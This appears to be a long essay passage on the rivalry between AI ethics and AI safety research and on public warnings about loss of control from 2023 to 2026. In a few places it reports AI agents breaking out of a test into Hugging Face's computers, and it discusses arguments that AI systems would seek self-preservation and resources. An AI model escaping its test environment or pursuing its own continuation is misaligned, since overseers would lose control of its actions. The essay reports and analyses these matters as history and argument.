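Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, made the distraction argument at length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that AI systems already cause or make easier, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They argued that talk of extinction directs regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". If officials ranked risks by size, extinction would outrank every present harm, and they might never get to helping the people suffering now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this "deferred justice".

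Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of such a diversion in investment, legislation or funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, accused industry of trying to "pivot" the discussion to hypothetical risks, but EPIC (2024) reported that the focus was "now squarely on the present".

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction changes what the public worries about. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

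Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the finding and noted that Hoes was hardly biased in its favour, since she had announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

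These experiments address only one version of the charge. They measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines, whereas Crawford, Hanna and Bender were mainly worried about researchers and regulators. A politician with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address, while a survey respondent can be concerned about both. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the study's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

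### Whose interests the warnings serve

Hanna and Bender also argued that AI companies benefit from the warnings. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It can also offer to discuss rules for machines that do not exist yet, while its present products escape attention. They cited the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made what Hanna and Bender called "toothless voluntary commitments" on the most significant risks.

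Critics of extinction warnings also objected to the evidence. They argued that too much research from AI companies is "junk science" that nobody can reproduce, and that people who fear extinction then cite it. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but it did not disclose the data. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but it concerns how capable a particular model is. Russell's argument about badly stated objectives did not rest on any company's report.

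Hanna and Bender also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and called the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue a fantasy. The Magic 8 Ball comparison is hard to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into computers at Hugging Face, although that incident was still very far from the destruction of humanity.

Safety researchers reply that the concern is much older than the companies. Wang criticizes how these researchers use the word "safety" but traces their worry to the early days of cybernetics, quoting Wiener's 1960 warning about "the dominance of the machine". Neither Turing nor Wiener was selling AI products. The reply is right about where the concern came from, but a company can still exploit a worry that other people hold sincerely.

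The companies' response to regulation is more informative. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which was chiefly about catastrophes. If extinction talk were only a way to steer lawmakers away from present products, the companies should have liked the bill. But they may have wanted talk of extinction without legislation, which would fit Hanna and Bender's view that voluntary promises were a substitute for binding rules.

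### The charge of descent from eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious version of the ethics case in 2024. Torres had been a longtermist, someone who thinks effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

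*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument, which begins with Francis Galton and other eugenicists who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and Gebru and Torres connect the other six movements to it through their ideas and members. They find the old prejudices in the new movements, for example in a preoccupation with IQ. They also argue that billionaires who share these ideas, including Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz, have driven much of the research on AGI. In their account, people who promise paradise from AGI and people who fear doom are "two sides of the same coin", and presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products.

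Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label identifies assumptions common to many debates in Silicon Valley. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things. Republicans and Democrats, for example, both believe in elections. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. Some effective altruists accept the argument about AI risk without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so Torres and Yudkowsky are closer on policy than their dispute suggests.

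An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. A bad origin is a reason to check an idea's argument and evidence carefully, especially if its supporters mostly fund and review each other's work, as Ahmed and colleagues suggest they do.

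Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and a system intended for every use cannot be adequately tested this way. They therefore recommend building systems with well-defined purposes. Many people who fear losing control of AI could accept that advice.

### Whose harms count as real

Both groups did boundary-work by saying which harms deserve to be taken seriously. Hanna and Bender contrasted "real harm" with hype. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price quotes and criticises, called for "serious discussion about actual risks" and described talk of existential risk as fearmongering. On the safety side, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that year that Gebru's and Mitchell's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the possibility of machines taking over. Some engineers also complain that words such as "justice"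 are too vague to guide model design. *Mind the Gap* calls this the Scoping Argument.

Science is expected to rest on evidence, be precise and deal with important matters, and Gieryn's theory describes well how each side chose which of these qualities to emphasise. Ethics researchers emphasised evidence, which favours harms that have already happened, while safety researchers emphasised scale and technical precision. Vice President Kamala Harris tried to take over the safety side's word "existential". Wang recalls that in November 2023 Harris asked whether an abusive partner's threat to use deepfake photographs is not "existential" for the woman threatened.

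Ethics critics have offered some evidence that the subject is too speculative. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of them tied the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar states, which Russell's argument does not require. But the search used terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so it would have missed much of the technical research, which does not usually use those terms. The review is a good reason to distrust the academic literature that explicitly discusses extinction, but a weaker reason to distrust the experiments on reward hacking.

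In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues offer their survey as a "corrective" to AI safety. In 2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing worried them most. Only 3 per cent gave an answer about existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. But only 4.5 per cent named bias, the founding subject of AI ethics. Neither group's central worry was typical of the field, although AI ethics also covers some of the more common answers, such as misinformation.

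### How far apart the two groups are

In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI ethics and AI safety. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, FAccT and AI, Ethics, and Society. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that were safety keywords, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 pure ethics. Fewer than 10 per cent of the papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between safety and ethics.

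Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had co-written a paper, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links were within one camp. Their other figures imply that random pairing would have given about 51 per cent. The two groups were also farther apart in the network as a whole. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent if the labels had been random.

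The separation is therefore real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. A safety paper links its authors and also gives each of them a safety score, so co-authors will look alike even if nobody avoids the other camp. Any two specialities would show some of this effect, and the study does not compare safety and ethics with another pair.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject. But the calculation must have included people with some work on both. Co-authors share their paper's score, so a link between the camps cannot join someone who has written only on safety to someone who has written only on ethics. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent were mixed.

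The study also warns that communication between the camps depends on a few well-connected people, since the top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. The share is still 53 per cent when the camp labels are shuffled at random, so most of this dependence comes from the overall structure of the network.

### Attempts at union

In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed that researchers stop dividing the subject into near-term and long-term issues. They argued that these labels conflate how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. A present-day system might, for example, have effects that last for generations. Atoosa Kasirzadeh later described an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock. If catastrophe can happen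 in this way, work on present harms also reduces long-term risk.

Present and future harms can also have the same cause. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used predicted future costs to identify the patients with the greatest medical needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. A safety researcher could correctly call this a badly specified objective, and an ethics researcher could correctly say that it reproduced an existing inequality. Harms with the same cause may still need different remedies, however. Engineers could correct this software by choosing a better measure of illness, but that might not be enough for a future system that, unlike this one, could resist correction.

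Governments have used the loose term "AI safety" to bring the two groups' concerns together. Wang notes that in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety seemed to include civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wang also sees a danger in the term's flexibility, which let officials present controls on chip exports to China as a safety measure even though rivalry with China might itself increase the risk of catastrophe.

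The most deliberate attempt to unite the two camps is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, it works on the technical foundations of provably safe and ethical AI and campaigns for enforceable rules beyond industry self-regulation. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* lists Russell, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the attendees of the association's first conference, in Paris in February 2025. Some of their critics came too. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* names Mitchell among the prominent voices there, and ICT4Peace recommends a presentation by Crawford.

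Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, in February 2026. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session there that included an index of AI and human rights. Oxford had closed Bostrom's institute, but the university's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined the association as an affiliate.

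An ethics critic might still see a merger on the safety side's terms. Russell is the association's president, and much of its known support comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1.85 million, and a second notice under the same title (2026) records another of $1.95 million. Roytburg and Miller, who praise the association, point out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. But the two groups present work at the same conference, so the association comes closer to Star's standard for a boundary object than a shared slogan would.

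Political campaigners have formed a broader alliance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Hanna and Bender had cited the 2023 actors' strike as a response to harm that AI was already doing.

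## Public warnings by leading scientists, 2023–2026

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn that people might lose control of AI. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks behind almost all modern AI. Their standing in the field made it much harder for critics to dismiss a warning by pointing to who had given it. When others had given earlier warnings, critics could call Hawking a physicist, Bostrom a philosopher and Russell a relic of the AI that came before deep learning.

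### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, Hinton remarked that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that he had left Google, partly so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and also wanted to retire. He now guessed that machines would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, though "without much confidence".

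Hinton had two main reasons. First, large language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 could produce far more facts than any person knows. He inferred that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain. Second, engineers can run many identical copies of a network on different data and then combine the changes in their connections, so that each copy gains what the others have learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language.

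The point about copies describes how engineers train large networks. The comparison with the brain is weaker, because a connection in a network may not do the same job as one in the brain, and a program can store many facts without being able to plan. Both points are mainly about how soon machines might surpass people. Hinton had changed his mind about timing because of the same kind of evidence that had reassured the AAAI panel when progress was slow.

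Bengio had signed the 2015 open letter, but in January 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that some people were grossly overestimating the field's progress. He became worried in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mainly because such programs could already converse well enough to pass for a person. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it might take between a few years and two decades.

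Bengio also admitted that he had known the arguments about loss of control for years without giving them enough weight, partly because researchers want to believe that their work does good. Having changed his mind, he has some reason to criticize his earlier views. Still, he was describing his own motives rather than his colleagues', and Gieryn's theory predicts interests of this kind. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that predicts and explains things but has no goals of its own.

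### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not change his mind. In May 2023 he wrote that discussing how to make superhuman AI safe was premature until someone had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

He argues that language models learn mostly from text and so lack an understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan. In his view, making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He expects engineers to give AI systems objectives and firm limits, and to improve these by trial and error,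 as they did with jet engines.

The argument about domination works against film plots, but it is a poor reply to Omohundro, whose machine gathers resources only as a means to its goal. LeCun relies on firm limits to prevent this, but people would have to state those correctly too. His view of language models also looks weaker than it did in 2023. In a comment published with the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described AI as "making frontier math breakthroughs" only four years after most people first met a program that could understand language. Mathematics tests reasoning much more than knowledge of the physical world, so LeCun may still be right about the latter. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the question.

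Two of the three prizewinners were alarmed and one was not. Critics could therefore no longer cite credentials to dismiss the subject, though credentials could not prove that the risk was real.

### From research to restriction

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter had asked for more research. The institute went much further in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and later went further still with the superintelligence statement that Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Between those two statements, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the single sentence about extinction that *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes. Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors made a longer case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024.

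| Statement | Organiser | Demand | Some of the names | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Russell, Selman, Omohundro, Musk | How likely a catastrophe is, and how soon |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Any measure, date or probability |
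| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Its 25 authors | Much more safety research, and governments able to halt dangerous work | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Krueger | An agreed account of how the risks arise |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Who would enforce the ban and measure agreement |
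| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for international tools to slow automated AI research | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | When to use the tools |

The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Selman's was among the most telling, because his 2009 panel had suggested reassuring the public about loss of control. He now endorsed a letter that included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The same passage also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, so people with more immediate concerns could sign too. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. They also asked for audits, legal liability and public money for safety research. Hinton did not sign because he was still at Google and did not want to criticise it publicly. He also thought that China would carry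 on if America stopped.

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, but two months later all three endorsed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement was more frightening than the letter and far harder to mistake for a warning about chatbots and jobs, but it committed them to no specific action. Their endorsement showed that people inside the field, not only outsiders, used the word "extinction".

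Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors expected companies to build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and warned that this could end in "an irreversible loss of human control". They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, limit their independence and stop their development if necessary. Wiener had raised the basic concern in the same journal 64 years earlier.

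Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the institute released the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. The statement is the most restrictive of the five, but its scope is unclear. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes its preamble, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The organisers' press release set the threshold at "most" such tasks, which engineers would reach sooner. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but another reader could fairly interpret the same words as a ban that might last for decades.

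Company leaders mostly did not sign the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but no executives from those firms. Of the chief executives at the eight companies it checked, it found that only Zhang Peng of the Chinese company Z.ai had signed.

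In July 2026 some of those executives did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, along with more than a thousand of their employees. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. This is a more cautious version of Good's intelligence explosion. They asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. They explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

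The demands therefore shifted from research towards restrictions, but the people who would have to obey the strongest demand did not make it. Executives signed statements that described a danger without proposing a remedy, or requests for tools that somebody might use later.

### What a signature shows

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, to check whether signing meant believing the letter's claims, as newspapers tend to assume. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories mostly wanted to slow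 a commercial race or to make regulators and the public pay attention, and some worried about misinformation or jobs.

Only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and the work was a course project, so the proportions are rough. But a few such cases are enough to show that a signature can mean much less than agreement. The organisers, the Future of Life Institute, accepted this in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that most signatories had not helped write the letter and that some did not fully agree with it. They also admitted that pranksters had added some false names.

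Someone who signs a warning is at least willing to be publicly associated with its claim. That matters for legitimacy, but it is weak evidence of how probable the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Hinton's explicit estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years is better evidence of his beliefs than his name on a list. A missing name is also hard to interpret, as Hinton's absence from the pause letter shows.

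In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

### What governments took up

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. In 2016 the White House had concluded that such long-term fears should have little influence on policy. Later summits had different priorities, and their hosts dropped "safety" from the title. Paris held an AI Action Summit in 2025, and New Delhi held an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

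The Bletchley governments also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was. This position was more cautious than Bengio's own, as one would expect in a document that needs many people's agreement. Five months after it was published, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and into Hugging Face's computers.

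In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

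Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that superintelligence is the wrong centre for policy. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They prioritise reforming institutions and making society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

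Their disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is largely about what would happen inside an AI company once AI did most of its research. Hospitals and courts adopt new tools slowly, which would limit AI's effects on them. A company improving its own models on its own computers would face much less delay. But if open-ended research remains hard for AI, the company would still depend on people, and there would be more time to respond.

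### Who may be called safe

By 2026 a reputation for worrying about AI had become commercially valuable. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, praised its "safety-first" culture, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", language that researchers had once avoided to protect their reputations.

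On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the Center's more specific charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

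The signatories were an unlikely group. They included Dietterich, who had thought the risk very small in 2015; Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute; Émile Torres, who connects that institute's ideas with eugenics; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were not among the names published at the launch. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

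Soares and Verdon are unlikely to agree on what a safe AI company would do, and the statement does not define one. They seem to share a distrust of a company that might gain enormous power while claiming to act for everyone's good. The list is good evidence of that distrust but poor evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, which the statement's introduction also described as racing. The organisers singled out Anthropic because it is the only one that presents itself as a safety company.

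This is the kind of boundary-work Gieryn found in Edinburgh, but the disputed label is now "safe" instead of "scientific". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, so he, like Anthropic, has a stake in what the word means.

Anthropic did drop its commitments. Whether it sought self-serving regulation depends partly on a draft bill that leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the bill merely put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it will settle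 for.

Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's fullest defence on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a careful company at the front of the field can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy any safety practice that attracts job candidates and customers to Anthropic. He admitted that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so large. Instead, he proposed laws that would require companies to carry out risk assessments, undergo audits and host outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

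Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it to help build better ones. Delaying training puts Anthropic at a greater competitive disadvantage than signing a public warning would, since by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

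Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, one of the forecasters, Lifland (2026), called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

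People outside Anthropic cannot easily check the delay either. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished training one set of models and moved on to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public announcement.

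## What professional societies and conferences accept now

Hinton, Bengio and the employees of AI companies signed their warnings as individuals. A professional society has to speak for members who disagree with one another, and governments and journalists tend to treat its statements as the view of the whole profession. Its publications and conference topics can therefore show more about whether long-term risk concerns are seen as legitimate than a list of famous names can. But a few volunteers usually write a society's documents, so it matters who wrote them and whether the society endorsed them.

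### Three responses to the alarm of 2023

Within weeks of the pause letter, 19 current, former and incoming presidents of AAAI published a letter offering "a balanced perspective" on AI. They began with its benefits, such as cancer screening and working out the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. They then listed concerns about errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, new tools for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. They did not list loss of control or extinction, and came closest to these when they encouraged work on "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI". The New York Times nevertheless described their letter as a warning about AI's risks.

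Seven of the 19 presidents who signed the letter had sat on the 2009 panel, including its chairs, Horvitz and Selman. The letter did not repeat the panel's public statement that radical outcomes were unlikely. Selman had also signed the pause letter, which, unlike the presidents' letter, mentioned loss of control. This difference does not mean he changed his mind, because a letter signed by all 19 presidents would include only what they all accepted.

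BCS, Britain's chartered institute for information technology, was much blunter. It wrote and circulated a letter that begins, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". BCS invited signatures on 7 June, about a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and had more than 1,370 when the letter came out on 18 July (Fortune, 2023). In the letter, BCS gives no reason for the denial. It goes on to say that AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about its development and use. If the wrong decisions could prevent that outcome, BCS needed to argue that they could not also lead to a catastrophe.

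Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the signatories believed that AI "won't grow up like The Terminator", and took the letter as proof that the "tech community" did not expect a nightmare. The letter cannot prove that, because its signatories were volunteers. Some were AI researchers, such as Austin Tate of Edinburgh, but others included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the head of the think tank Demos. Like Hawking, these two were not computer scientists and would have failed the test that Schmidt applied to him.

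Parmar wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, so licensing would probably expand its authority, which is the first of Gieryn's occasions for boundary-work. Licensing may still be a good idea, since many countries license doctors and engineers for sound reasons.

The third response came from FAccT, the fairness conference. VentureBeat reported that more than 150 people had signed its "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" while the conference was meeting in Chicago that June. FAccT now lists its executive committee and over 250 others as signatories. The statement names biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care, and language models that make manipulation and misinformation worse. It neither endorses nor denies the risk of extinction. The signatories wrote that their research "has long anticipated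 harmful impacts" and that "we already have tools" for a safer future. If policy should rest on existing research, the researchers who did it should advise on policy, and a danger that nobody has yet observed will carry less weight.

The statement covers AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", so someone worried about superintelligence could sign it honestly. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Dietterich and Conitzer signed, as did David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who had written the 2020 research agenda on human extinction. Three months after the dispute over the pause letter, people from both camps could agree on this statement, which did not address the subject of that dispute.

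Only BCS excluded existential risk outright. But BCS and the AAAI presidents both wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. BCS said explicitly that regulation should leave the technology itself alone, and the presidents asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications" and to give scientists enough resources to study large models. Societies of computing professionals have an obvious interest in this approach because it protects their members' freedom to do research. Regulating use suits dangers that come from misuse, but it suits loss of control less well, because a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous before anyone put it to use.

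### AAAI's reports of 2009 and 2025

AAAI's next major statement was the report of its 2025 panel. Francesca Rossi, the outgoing president, announced it at that year's conference, according to *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025). The panel's report covers 17 topics, from hardware to geopolitics, whereas the 2009 panel was specifically about long-term futures. The two can still be compared on the same points.

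| | 2009 interim report | 2025 chapter on ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Two chairs, on behalf of the panel | Two named chairs, Conitzer and Russell |
| Where the alarm comes from | Lay people, futurists and fiction | Turing, philosophers and, lately, leading AI researchers |
| Loss of control | Unlikely | A consequence of building machines more capable than people |
| Main advice | Reassure the public and study how to verify systems | Study safety and ethics together |

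Some of the difference comes from how the panels worked. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman summarised everyone's views, and their summary omitted McAllester's dissent. In 2025 each chapter had its own chairs, and the other members commented and contributed. The chapter on ethics and safety is therefore mainly evidence of what its chairs, Conitzer and Russell, think. It also shows that colleagues such as Etzioni, who had campaigned against Bostrom's warnings in 2016, were willing to publish alongside it.

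Rossi chose the other 24 members. At least four of the 25 (Rossi, Conitzer, Russell and Dietterich) had won grants from the programme Musk funded in 2015. All four would probably have been eligible without the grants. But the donors had hoped to make the subject normal among senior academics, and ten years later some of those academics were writing for the field's main society.

In AAAI's 2025 report, Conitzer and Russell write that outsiders came to dominate the subject because AI researchers had abandoned it. Researchers learned from the field's failures to "avoid speculating about the future", they write, and others, "for example philosophers such as Nick Bostrom", took over this role. This nearly reverses the 2009 account, in which Horvitz and Selman treated the popularity of radical scenarios among outsiders as a reason to calm people down.

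Conitzer and Russell's chapter is candid about the field but gives an incomplete account of the outsiders. A chapter of about three pages with 14 references has to leave people out, but this one credits Bostrom, a philosopher with an Oxford post, and doesn't mention Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer whose institute took up the subject before Bostrom founded his own. It also doesn't mention Omohundro, though it uses his argument about self-preservation and gathering resources. Conitzer and Russell call such goals "logical necessities", a stronger claim than Omohundro's, since he thought that designers could avoid the problem if they took special care.

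Conitzer and Russell describe machines taking control as "the obvious consequence" of making them more capable than humans, but they give no date or probability. They also think some speculation has come true. Five years earlier, they write, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system by telling it to choose the answer that sounds most like a wise person such as Gandhi. They call current alignment methods "extremely brittle". As an example of a new danger, they cite a chemistry program meant to avoid toxic molecules. Researchers made it design highly toxic ones by flipping a sign.

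The chapter's opening summary is more conventional. It names cybercrime and autonomous weapons as threats that need immediate attention, but does not mention loss of control. An official who read only the summaries would not learn that AAAI's report contains Turing's warning.

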